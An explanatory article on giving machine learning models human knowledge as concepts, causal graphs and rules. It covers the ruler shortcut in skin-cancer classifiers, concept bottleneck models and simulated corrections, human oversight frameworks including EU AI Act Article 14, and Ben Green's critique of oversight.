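# Steering machine learning models with human-provided concepts and causal knowledge

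## What people can tell a model, and how the model takes it in

A machine learning model usually learns from examples. Developers collect many inputs together with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers come close to the right ones. People often know things about the task that the examples do not contain. A dermatologist knows which signs of skin cancer matter, and an engineer knows which valve affects which pressure. Researchers have developed many ways to give a model this knowledge directly, as named concepts, statements about cause and effect, or rules. Advocates hope these methods will make models more accurate. They also argue that people who can steer a model in terms they understand have more control over it and better grounds for trusting it.

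Dermatologists photograph suspicious moles in close-up and often lay a small ruler beside the mole to record its size. As *CAMEO* (2026) points out, clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often beside cancers. A model can therefore reduce its errors on these photographs by treating the ruler as evidence of cancer.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested how scale bars, the ruler markings in skin photographs, affect a classifier already on the market. They digitally added bars from different manufacturers to photographs of 130 lesions, of which 107 were harmless moles and 23 were melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer). Without a bar, the classifier correctly identified 87.9% of the harmless moles. With four of the six bars, that share fell to between 0 and 43.9%.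 Its detection of melanomas did not change significantly, though 23 melanomas are too few to reveal a small change. The test shows that the bars altered the output, probably because scale bars were linked with cancer in the training photographs, but it could not establish that reason. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examined the inside of a different skin-lesion network and found a component that responded to scale bars and contributed slightly more to the answer "melanoma".

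A doctor can settle the matter in a sentence: a ruler is no sign of cancer. How could she tell the model so?

### Why more labels are a poor way to say it

The ways people can give a model knowledge depend on how it learns. *Training* adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, so that its predictions fit the examples. A *label* is the right answer that comes with an example, here "melanoma" or "benign". A *feature* is a property of the input that the model can use to make predictions, such as a word in an email or a pattern of pixels in a photograph. The *loss function* is a formula that turns the model's errors into a single number, and training adjusts the weights to make that number as small as possible. *Regularization* adds a penalty to the loss for something other than a wrong answer, often for large weights, so that training favours some solutions over others that fit the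 data equally well.

With labels alone, the doctor can say only whether each photograph shows cancer. Suppose every melanoma is photographed beside a ruler and no harmless mole is. A model that uses the ruler will get the same score as one that uses the mole, and another thousand photographs from the same clinic will not distinguish the two. Photographs of harmless moles with rulers would, but somebody has to know they are missing and take them.

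*Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) gives an everyday example of the problem. A user can tell an email sorter that a colleague's message about baseball is personal, not work, without being able to control which words the sorter uses.

### Concepts, causes and rules

A *concept* is a property with a name people understand, such as "ruler" or "ragged border", that a model represents and can use in a prediction. Somebody may well have to label photographs for the concept too, but those labels describe what is in the picture, not the diagnosis. Once the model represents "ruler", the doctor can refer to that concept in feedback to the model.

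Causal knowledge concerns what would change if something else changed. The doctor knows that a worrying mole makes her reach for the ruler, and that the ruler does not affect the mole. A *causal graph* is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Here, one arrow would run from the look of the mole to the doctor's worry and another from her worry to the ruler, with none running back. Adding a ruler should therefore not change the diagnosis, which Winkler and colleagues checked by pasting in the bars. Their test was a *causal intervention*, which sets a variable to a value from outside so that its usual causes (here, the doctor's worry) no longer determine it. Labels from routine practice record how often rulers and cancers occur together, but by themselves they cannot show what an intervention would do.

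Rules and other constraints, such as "never use the ruler", limit what the model may compute, whatever patterns the data contain. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) surveys the forms that such knowledge takes, which include if-then rules, physical limits (nothing travels faster than light) and invariances, which require the same answer after a change such as rotating the picture. Unlike a label, which covers one example, a rule also applies to inputs that nobody has collected yet.

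In practice the categories overlap. Nobody can apply "never use the ruler" to a photograph until the model has some representation of a ruler, and the doctor's reason for the rule is causal. In all the categories, the knowledge exists separately from the data and somebody builds it in explicitly, which von Rueden and colleagues require in their definition of informed machine learning. They also observe that the more formally people express their knowledge, the more easily a learning system can take it in, and the doctor's sentence is not yet formal at all.

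### Where the knowledge enters

Von Rueden and colleagues name four points at which knowledge can enter a model's development: the training data, the set of possible models, the learning algorithm and the finished result. For the ruler, it helps to treat the choice of inputs separately from the rest of the data and to add the period after deployment, when users can still correct the model.

The most direct method is to keep misleading features out of the input. Surgical ink causes much the same problem as rulers. According to a Healio news report, *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), one network correctly identified 84.1% of harmless moles on unmarked skin but only 45.8% when the skin had ink marks. Cropping out the marks significantly improved the result. Developers can remove such features, and whoever takes the photographs can keep them out of the frame.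 Anything left out cannot affect the prediction, but the method fails when a ruler lies across the mole.

A developer can also build the knowledge into the architecture, the model's internal layout. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A domain expert typically chooses the concepts. If she leaves out "ruler", the final step receives no input labeled "ruler".

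The loss function offers a less absolute route. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, used it for the ruler rule itself. They first grouped maps of the image regions that a network had used, and people put names to the groups: rulers, hairs, dark corners. For each concept they gathered 70 photographs that showed it and 70 that did not, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart inside the network. That gave every new photograph a score for every concept, and a final layer predicted the diagnosis from the scores. They then trained this layer with a loss of the following form:

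$$
\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda_1 \cdot \text{weight penalty} + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,d} H_{id}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial c_{id}}\sum_k \hat{y}_{ik}\right)^{2}
$$

Here $c_{id}$ is the score of concept $d$ in photograph $i$, and $\hat{y}_{ik}$ is the model's output for diagnosis $k$. The derivative measures how much the output would change if the concept score changed slightly. The table $H$ holds the human instruction, with a 1 wherever a concept is irrelevant and a 0 everywhere else. Filling the "ruler" column with 1s therefore penalizes the model for letting the ruler affect its answer. $\lambda_2$ sets the size of the penalty, so the instruction strongly discourages using the ruler but does not forbid it. One table covers the whole dataset, so people don't have to mark up each photograph.

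The gain varied greatly with the nuisance. On the ruler photographs, average accuracy over five runs rose from 77.9 to 80.4%, well within the run-to-run spread of more than six points. On photographs with dark corners, it rose from 60.9 to 83.2%. The researchers had arranged the data so that the nuisance fully identified one diagnosis in training but not in testing, which favours a method that removes it. They also wrote the rules themselves, so the experiment gives little evidence of what a practising doctor would have entered. In their ruler set, the rulers appeared with the harmless moles. The doctor's sentence works whichever diagnosis the rulers accompany, because it states only that the ruler is irrelevant.

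Developers can put the same knowledge into the training data. *CAMEO* proposes editing the skin around a lesion but not the lesion itself, mainly because background skin tone can become a false cue. Using what the doctor said about rulers, a developer could paste them beside both harmless and cancerous moles until a ruler no longer predicted whether a mole was cancerous.

End users can correct a model after deployment. Teso and colleagues describe EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows which words count towards which folder and lets the user raise or lower their importance. These changes also affect how it sorts later messages. In a model built on concepts, a doctor could make a *concept correction* by replacing a concept value that the model predicted wrongly for her patient. This fixes only that case unless somebody feeds the correction back into training.

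A developer without an expert may ask a language model to list the relevant concepts or guess which variable causes which. This saves experts' time, but the knowledge then comes from a machine, and someone still has to check it.

### From written rules to users' advice

Von Rueden and colleagues trace the idea of combining knowledge with data to weather forecasting in the 1950s. They note that by the 1990s researchers were joining knowledge bases with training data in knowledge-based neural networks, a line of work that includes a 1994 paper by Towell and Shavlik. In most such work, an expert supplied the knowledge and the designer of the algorithm encoded it before anyone used the system. That leaves the question of what ordinary users would say if they had the chance.

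In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues gave 13 students without computer science backgrounds printed emails from a set of 122, each with the folder that a learning algorithm had chosen and an explanation of the choice. They gave the students pens and asked them to help improve the predictions with whatever kind of feedback they liked. Of the 331 suggestions collected, 53% proposed adding or dropping features, 12% concerned the weight of a feature, and 5% proposed combinations of features. One participant wanted the sorter to recognise a first and last name together, and to treat typing errors as a sign of personal mail. The researchers judged that existing algorithms could incorporate roughly half of the suggestions.

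The students disagreed with the algorithm on 28% of the messages. Judged by the original owner's filing, the students were right in most of these disagreements (22% of all messages) and wrong in the rest (6%).

Two years later, the group tested the advice in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) by feeding the recorded suggestions into a simple word-based classifier in two ways. The first treated the suggestions as constraints, so the classifier dropped words a student had rejected and had to give positive weight to words a student had stressed. For advice on keyword explanations, average accuracy was about 5% lower than when the classifier received only the corrected folders. Students had often named words whose importance the classifier had already learned, such as "enron" for the Enron News folder, and some constraints forced it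 into worse settings overall.

The second method, user co-training, built a separate small classifier from each student's chosen words. This classifier counted how many of each folder's words appeared in a message. Together, it and the ordinary classifier picked out the messages they could file most confidently, which were then added to the training set. With the keyword advice, this method beat folder corrections alone for 11 of the 13 students. With advice on explanations that pointed to a similar message, the improvement was not statistically significant. The test was small, with mail from one person and only two folders. Even so, the same advice from the same people improved results with this method and worsened them with the other, so giving a model true and useful information about a task does not always help.

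### Trust, reliance and two kinds of control

Teso and colleagues claim that people who understand a model can correct it, and that being able to correct it helps them decide how far to trust it. This is plausible, but it combines several things that researchers measure separately.

*Trust* is a person's attitude towards a system's competence and reliability, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is the act of following the system's output. *Controllability* is how far a person's input changes the model's behaviour in the way the person intended. *Perceived control* is how much control the person reports having.

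In a hypothetical case, the doctor's clinic buys a classifier with a button marked "ignore the ruler". An update makes the button light up and display a thank-you message, but a programming fault halves the button's effect on the diagnosis. Her perceived control rises while controllability falls. The next update repairs the fault and removes the light, so controllability rises and her perceived control falls. Now that her corrections work, she notices how many the classifier needs, and she trusts it less. But the clinic is busy that week, so she relies on it more, accepting more of its diagnoses without checking them. Later a favourable audit restores her trust, but at the same time the hospital starts to require an independent reading of every photograph, so she follows the classifier less often.

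Reliance on a model is appropriate when people follow its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones, so more reliance is not in itself an improvement. For example, in the test by Winkler and colleagues, a doctor who followed every output for images with the worst of the scale bars would have treated all 107 harmless moles as melanomas.

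## The argument that supplied knowledge supports human oversight

*Human oversight* means monitoring an AI system with the knowledge and power to prevent or correct harmful results. A doctor who accepts every diagnosis from a skin-cancer classifier is not overseeing it, even if she signs each report. Concepts, causal knowledge and rules seem well suited to giving her that knowledge and power, since she can see what the model has recognised and change it where it is wrong, but whether they do depends on what oversight requires.

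### Meaningful human control

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep such control, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it was. A person's presence is not enough, since someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

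*Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant facts and with the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Right answers alone therefore do not establish tracking, which also depends on what the system would have done had the facts been different. For example, one classifier told wolves from huskies without error by checking for snow in the background, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The ruler problem is a clinical example of the same fault, and the scale-bar experiment by Winkler and colleagues in effect tested for tracking.

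*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may justly hold her to account for those effects. Suppose the classifier's developer knows that it treats rulers as a sign of cancer but assumes that doctors will catch the mistakes and answer for them. The doctor accepts responsibility for her diagnoses but has no way of learning about the rulers. Neither meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders.

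The reasons that a system tracks can be those of a designer or a lawmaker instead of its operator. An expert who fills in the "ruler" column of a table like the one Yan and colleagues used may therefore have some control over the diagnoses of patients she never meets. But control does not make a system good. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know cannot comply with the laws of war has it under control on this account and is to blame for the result. Likewise, a model could follow an expert's mistaken rule perfectly and misdiagnose people.

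Other researchers often cite the two conditions. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the health-care literature, found 17 records that mention tracing and 12 that mention tracking, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

### What an overseer needs

When does a person who supervises a system actually reduce its risks? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, answer with four conditions:

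- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about her situation, including the risk, the state of the system, the interventions open to her and what each would do.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on any of the available courses of action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
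- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the high rankings of some applicants fails here, however much he knows.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so they summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The conditions can be met to different degrees. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas an admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard a ranking. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given case.

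The clinic's faulty "ignore the ruler" button, which lit up but only half worked, fails two of these conditions. The doctor has less causal power than she thinks, and she lacks epistemic access because she misjudges what pressing the button will do.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a preprint that shares two authors with the 2024 paper, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) shift the focus from the single overseer to the organisation around her. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread over several people, and measure its effectiveness by how much less likely and less severe it makes harm. They divide the work into at least three layers. In *real-time* oversight, somebody watches individual outputs and overrides harmful ones before they do damage, as a radiologist does when she corrects an AI-written report. In *systemic* oversight, people look for patterns across many cases,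 which leads to retraining or redesign. *Compliance* oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

Correcting a concept for one patient is part of the real-time layer, and adding a rule to the loss function is part of the systemic layer because it changes every later diagnosis. A doctor too busy to check each photograph might still report that the classifier misreads rulers, and a developer could then fix the fault for everyone.

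Gaube and colleagues also divide knowledge and power into conditions an organisation can check. For monitoring, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect and interpret it correctly. For intervention, she must be able and authorised to act, and a workable action must exist at that moment. A screen that lists concept values makes information available, but the doctor may still overlook the line "ruler: present", or read it without realising that it has affected the diagnosis.

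They applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it exposed the risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. Identifying such risks is useful for planning, but they report no measurements of whether the framework reduced harm.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires some of these conditions. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers human oversight in an article whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The article applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must design it, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures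 into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
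- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

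Article 14 thus obliges the provider to make oversight possible but does not oblige the doctor to notice anything. Article 26(2) deals with the competence, training, authority and support that overseers need. Sterz and colleagues compared Article 14 with their own conditions and found causal power, self-control and epistemic access in its list, but little about intentions. They also noticed that the list covers understanding the system's output but not its input, where the ruler appears.

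Article 14 does not require concepts or causal graphs. A doctor who can ignore the classifier can already override it. Concept corrections would let her change one wrong concept value and still use the rest of the model's work. Named concepts might also help her interpret the output, if they mean what she thinks they mean.

Providers do not have to comply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the new deadlines and lists human oversight among the delayed duties. The deadline for standalone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A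 skin-cancer classifier would normally belong to this second group. The European Commission marks no change to the wording of Article 14.

The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to specify how providers can comply (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). Sterz and colleagues judged the Act's article on human oversight too vague to determine whether oversight is effective in a particular case, and warned that courts might reject standards built on it.

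### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument that supplied knowledge supports oversight needs five premises.

| Premise | Oversight condition it serves | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The person's knowledge is correct. | Epistemic access | Compare what people tell the model with an independent standard, such as biopsy results. |
| 2. The model takes the knowledge up as meant. | Tracking, and the causal power of whoever supplies the knowledge | Change only the named property in the input, then check that the concept value and the output respond as they should. |
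| 3. The person notices when a correction is needed. | Epistemic access and self-control | Give people a mixture of right and wrong outputs, and count the errors they catch and the false alarms they raise. |
| 4. The correction changes the output as the person expects. | Causal power and epistemic access | Ask people to predict the effect of a correction before they make it. |
| 5. Decisions improve and trust comes to match performance. | Risk reduction, the purpose of all four conditions | Compare decisions made with and without corrections, and compare people's trust with the model's measured accuracy. |

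Each premise can fail while the others hold. In a study by Stumpf and colleagues, the students who gave feedback to an email-sorting program knew a lot about email but were sometimes wrong. Even correct knowledge may change the model in ways the person didn't intend. If the component labelled "ruler" responds to any straight dark line, a doctor's rule against using rulers will also make the model ignore some hairs and folds of skin.

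People who know a concept well can still fail to notice when the model gets it wrong. A doctor may be certain what a ragged border looks like and still miss that the model has wrongly marked one as absent, because it is the fortieth photograph of the afternoon. Researchers often avoid this difficulty with *simulated corrections*, in which a program replaces the model's concept values with those in the dataset's annotations. Such experiments can measure how corrections affect the output, but they treat the annotations as correct and rely on a program that does not get tired, so they assume that the adviser is right and knows where to look.

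It also leaves out what the adviser expects. Suppose the doctor changes "ragged border" from present to absent, and the model's estimate of melanoma goes up. Her correction had an effect, so she has some causal power, but she can't use it to steer the model because she doesn't know which way the estimate will move.

Even when the first four premises hold, decisions may not improve. The doctor might fix ten wrong concept values but make twelve right ones wrong. She might also assume that whatever she hasn't corrected is sound, so that being able to correct the model raises her trust without good reason. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and *synergy*, in which people rely on the system appropriately, up to the point where person and system together outperform either alone. Advocates who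 promise both better decisions and well-founded trust are aiming at synergy.

None of the argument's premises addresses whether the overseers have fitting intentions. If a hospital pays its doctors for each photograph they clear, the doctors have a reason not to correct the concept values, even when correcting them is easy.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, doubts that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 insisted on human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them assume people can provide effective oversight, and that most of the evidence goes against this assumption.

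In the studies he reviews, people defer to automated systems by failing to act when the system gives no alert and by following its advice when other evidence contradicts it. People also struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm's predictions are, so they discount good recommendations and accept bad ones, and they are typically wrong when they depart from the algorithm. Police officers have followed incorrect advice from algorithms they were supposed to oversee. There are exceptions, such as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores families for risk.

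Green also argues that a policy relying on oversight people cannot provide makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for its mistakes on to front-line staff. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. In 2025, he noted that reviewers of banned Gmail accounts have many cases and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

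Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but argue that better design can make oversight work. In one method they cite, the machine proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set holds a single answer, the machine decides; otherwise a person chooses from the set. This made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. Showing overseers system errors during their training can also help them spot such errors later. Another remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the machine's answer.

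The paper's own table of what helps and hinders oversight shows a limit to this reply. In the table, technical features such as ways to intervene and understandable outputs contribute only to causal power and epistemic access. Self-control and fitting intentions depend instead on training, motivation and how employers design the job. A model built on concepts is a technical feature, so at best it would supply two of the four things an overseer needs. Even those two are uncertain, because Gaube and colleagues warn that explanations guarantee neither real understanding nor reliable intervention.

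Green's evidence bears most directly on the premise that people notice when a correction is needed, and so indirectly on the premise that decisions improve and trust comes to match performance. It is much less relevant to whether the model uses knowledge as intended or responds to a correction, which researchers can test without an overseer. It also does not show that experts lack correct knowledge of their own field, although Gaube and colleagues worry that people who rely on AI for long enough may lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

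Green's objection does not cover every way of supplying knowledge, because by human oversight he means a person's judgment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction. An expert who stops the classifier from using rulers does so before the clinic adopts it. She has time to compare many photographs, and her rule holds even when a tired doctor is not paying attention. But somebody still has to discover that rulers are a problem, and the expert cannot foresee every misleading feature. The clinic depends on its doctors to catch errors from the features she misses, and by Green's standard it should first test them on photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

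## Concept bottleneck models and experiments with simulated corrections

With a concept bottleneck model, a doctor can correct a concept the model has detected in a photograph and get a new diagnosis. Researchers have mostly tested this with simulated corrections, in which no doctor takes part.

### From photograph to concepts to diagnosis

The idea behind concept bottleneck models predates the name. In 2009, researchers built systems that recognised faces and animals by first identifying named attributes, but neural networks that predicted the answer directly from the picture overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the approach with modern networks and studied what happens when the concept values are corrected.

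The model has two parts. The *concept encoder*, $g$, turns an input $x$ into one value for each concept. The *label predictor*, $f$, turns those values into the final prediction:

$$
\hat{y} = f(g(x))
$$

The label predictor never receives the photograph. When somebody replaces a concept value, the computer only has to rerun $f$, without retraining. Developers can build such a model from an ordinary neural network by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept's annotations. The training photographs therefore need concept annotations as well as labels, but new photographs need neither.

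Take an invented skin classifier with two concepts, "ragged border" and "several colours". For one mole, $g$ outputs 0.2 for the border and 0.9 for the colours. The label predictor gives them weights of 3 and 2, adds a constant (the bias) of −2.5, and converts the sum into a probability of melanoma:

$$
z = 3(0.2) + 2(0.9) - 2.5 = -0.1, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} \approx 0.48
$$

That is just under one half, so the classifier predicts "benign". The doctor sees that the border is ragged and changes the border value from 0.2 to 1. This raises $z$ to 2.3 and the probability to about 0.91, with the photograph and the weights unchanged.

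Correcting a concept changes a value inside the model, not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which often accompanies arthritis. Making a knee swell would not cause arthritis, but setting the model's swelling value to match a swollen knee can still improve its prediction. The concepts do not have to cause the label, although some newer designs arrange them by cause and effect.

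### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods. In the formulas, $x_i$ is a training input, $c_i$ its annotated concept values and $y_i$ its label. $L_C$ measures the error in the predicted concepts and $L_Y$ the error in the predicted label.

$$
\text{Independent:}\quad \min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big) \quad\text{and, separately,}\quad \min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big)
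$$

$$
\text{Sequential:}\quad \min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big), \quad\text{then}\quad \min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big)
$$

$$
\text{Joint:}\quad \min_{f,\,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big) \Big]
$$

In independent training, the label predictor learns from the annotated concept values, so it isn't exposed to the encoder's mistakes until the model is in use. In sequential training, it learns from the encoder's output and can adapt to those mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept errors. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the encoder's value for "ragged border" can stop reflecting whether the border is ragged when that improves the diagnosis.

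Developers still disagree about which training method to use. *What's in the Bottle* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works, found that joint and sequential training are both widespread and that no method dominates. According to the survey, independent training is usually best for corrections, but it can require concept annotations for both parts of the model. Joint training can cause leakage, in which a concept's value carries information about the label beyond the meaning of its name.

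### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the methods on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as whether the wing is black. For comparison, they trained a standard network without the concepts.

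| Model | X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The X-ray figures are root mean square errors, which weight large errors more heavily. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard model. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on the bird images, though joint training recovered most of the loss.

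Koh and colleagues also ran a test similar to the problem of the rulers. They cut the birds out of the photographs, pasted each species on to its own kind of background for training, and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so each concept appeared on many backgrounds in training, and the background was a poorer clue to the concept than to the species. Koh and colleagues warn that a different set of concepts might not give this protection.

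A program then simulated corrections by replacing the model's concept values with the annotated ones. On the X-rays, it followed a fixed order chosen beforehand using separate data, and replacing just two of the ten values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, it corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and took the groups in random order. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after it had corrected several groups.

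No person made these corrections, although the X-ray annotations came mostly from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues took the result as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would require more careful studies with people.

Corrections might also help less on other datasets than they did on these two. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts to decide the grade, so copying their concept values gives the model much of the reasoning behind the right answer. For the birds, Koh and colleagues replaced inconsistent annotations with the majority value for each species. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. A "corrected" wing colour may therefore describe the species instead of the bird in the picture. The program did not correct concepts for parts of the bird that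 were out of sight, but Koh and colleagues still call the bird results optimistic.

### Why equally accurate models respond differently

The independent X-ray model was slightly less accurate than the other two before any corrections and the most accurate once the program had replaced all ten values. The likely reason is that the label predictors were trained on different inputs. Suppose an encoder rarely gives "bone spur" more than 0.7, even when the spur is obvious. A label predictor trained on this encoder's outputs may treat 0.7 as strong evidence, and a radiologist who enters 1 is giving it a value it almost never received in training. An independent label predictor is trained on the annotated values instead.

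A low $\lambda$ did more damage. Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with $\lambda$ at 0.01 instead of 1, which gave predicting the grade far more weight than predicting the concepts. Replacing the model's concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error, so a radiologist who corrected the concepts perfectly would, on average, have made its grades worse.

When Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network that predicted the X-ray grade with a simple weighted sum, corrections helped less, even though the two versions had similar accuracy beforehand on both the concepts and the grade. This difference remains unexplained. It matters because a weighted sum is the kind of predictor a doctor can most easily check, and Knab and colleagues find it by far the most popular choice. The bird models also used a weighted sum, however, and corrections still improved them.

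In the sequential and joint bird models, the encoder passed on raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so no particular number meant that a concept was present. The program therefore marked a concept as present by entering the 95th percentile of its training scores, and as absent by entering the 5th. When Koh and colleagues passed on probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

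A clinic therefore cannot tell whether corrections will help from a model's ordinary accuracy or from the accuracy of the concept values. It has to correct some concept values in cases with known answers and check how the output changes.

### Which concept to ask about

People won't check all 112 concepts for every photograph, so a *correction policy* sets the order in which to check them. The order can be the same for every input, as it was for the X-rays, or chosen separately for each one.

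One way to choose which concept to check first is to estimate how much checking it would change the prediction. The invented skin classifier put the probability of a ragged border at 0.2. If the doctor found a ragged border, the probability of melanoma would rise from 0.48 to 0.91; otherwise, it would fall to 0.33. The average change, weighted by the probability of each finding, is about 0.20. For "several colours", which the classifier put at 0.9, the average change is about 0.08, so by this measure the doctor should check the border first.

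*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) describes two policies of this kind, Cooperative Prediction and Expected Change in Target Prediction, and points out two weaknesses. The calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many concepts, and a large expected change may not be towards the right answer. A policy called Skyline avoids the second weakness by picking the concept whose true value would most raise the probability of the correct label. Because it needs to know that label, it is useful in training but can't be used in a clinic.

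In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) considered emergency rooms, where staff have time to check only a few things. They approximated the label predictor with a sum of small decision trees, each combining at most three concepts. For each input, they ranked these combinations by how much their contributions varied between the possible labels, since those that vary most are most likely to change the prediction.

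On the ordinary bird photographs, the tree version was at first less accurate than a model with a weighted sum (75.9% against 79.8%), but overtook it after corrections to three combinations. On the birds with shuffled backgrounds, the tree version needed corrections to seven combinations to match the accuracy that the weighted-sum model reached with 30. Some of this gain comes from the trees themselves, which take yes-or-no values and so avoid the percentile problem.

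Shen and colleagues also tried the rankings on news articles and restaurant reviews. These had no concept annotations, so three doctoral students in statistics or computer science annotated a small set of texts that the model had got wrong. One review praised the food and service but asked for quieter music. The model gave it five stars instead of four because it put too much weight on "customer expectations", which the review didn't mention. Only the tree ranking led to the right rating, after one round of corrections. Over the whole set, it fixed more errors in fewer rounds than the other rankings, while a ranking based on the weighted sum did worse than choosing at random. Because the set contained only texts the model had got wrong, the test could not show whether corrections would also turn right answers into wrong ones.

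### Training a model to use corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that models respond unevenly to corrections because of how they are trained. Ordinary training includes no corrections, so the loss doesn't reward a model for using them well. To address this, their *intervention-aware concept embedding model* (IntCEM) adds simulated corrections to training.

IntCEM represents each concept by two lists of numbers, or embeddings, computed from the input. One stands for "present" and the other for "absent", and the model mixes them according to its estimated probability $\hat{p}$ that the concept is there:

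$$
\hat{\mathbf{c}} = \hat{p}\,\hat{\mathbf{c}}^{+} + (1-\hat{p})\,\hat{\mathbf{c}}^{-}
$$

A correction sets $\hat{p}$ to 1 or 0, which leaves only one of the two lists. A list can hold more information than a single value, so the model can stay accurate even if the developers left out some relevant concepts.

At each training step, the program draws a random number of corrections, $T$. A policy that forms part of the model selects a concept, the program fills in its annotated value, and the policy selects the next concept in the light of the change. After $T$ rounds, the program compares the predictions made before and after the corrections with the true label:

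$$
L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{\text{error before} + \gamma^{T}\,\text{error after}}{1+\gamma^{T}}, \qquad \gamma \ge 1
$$

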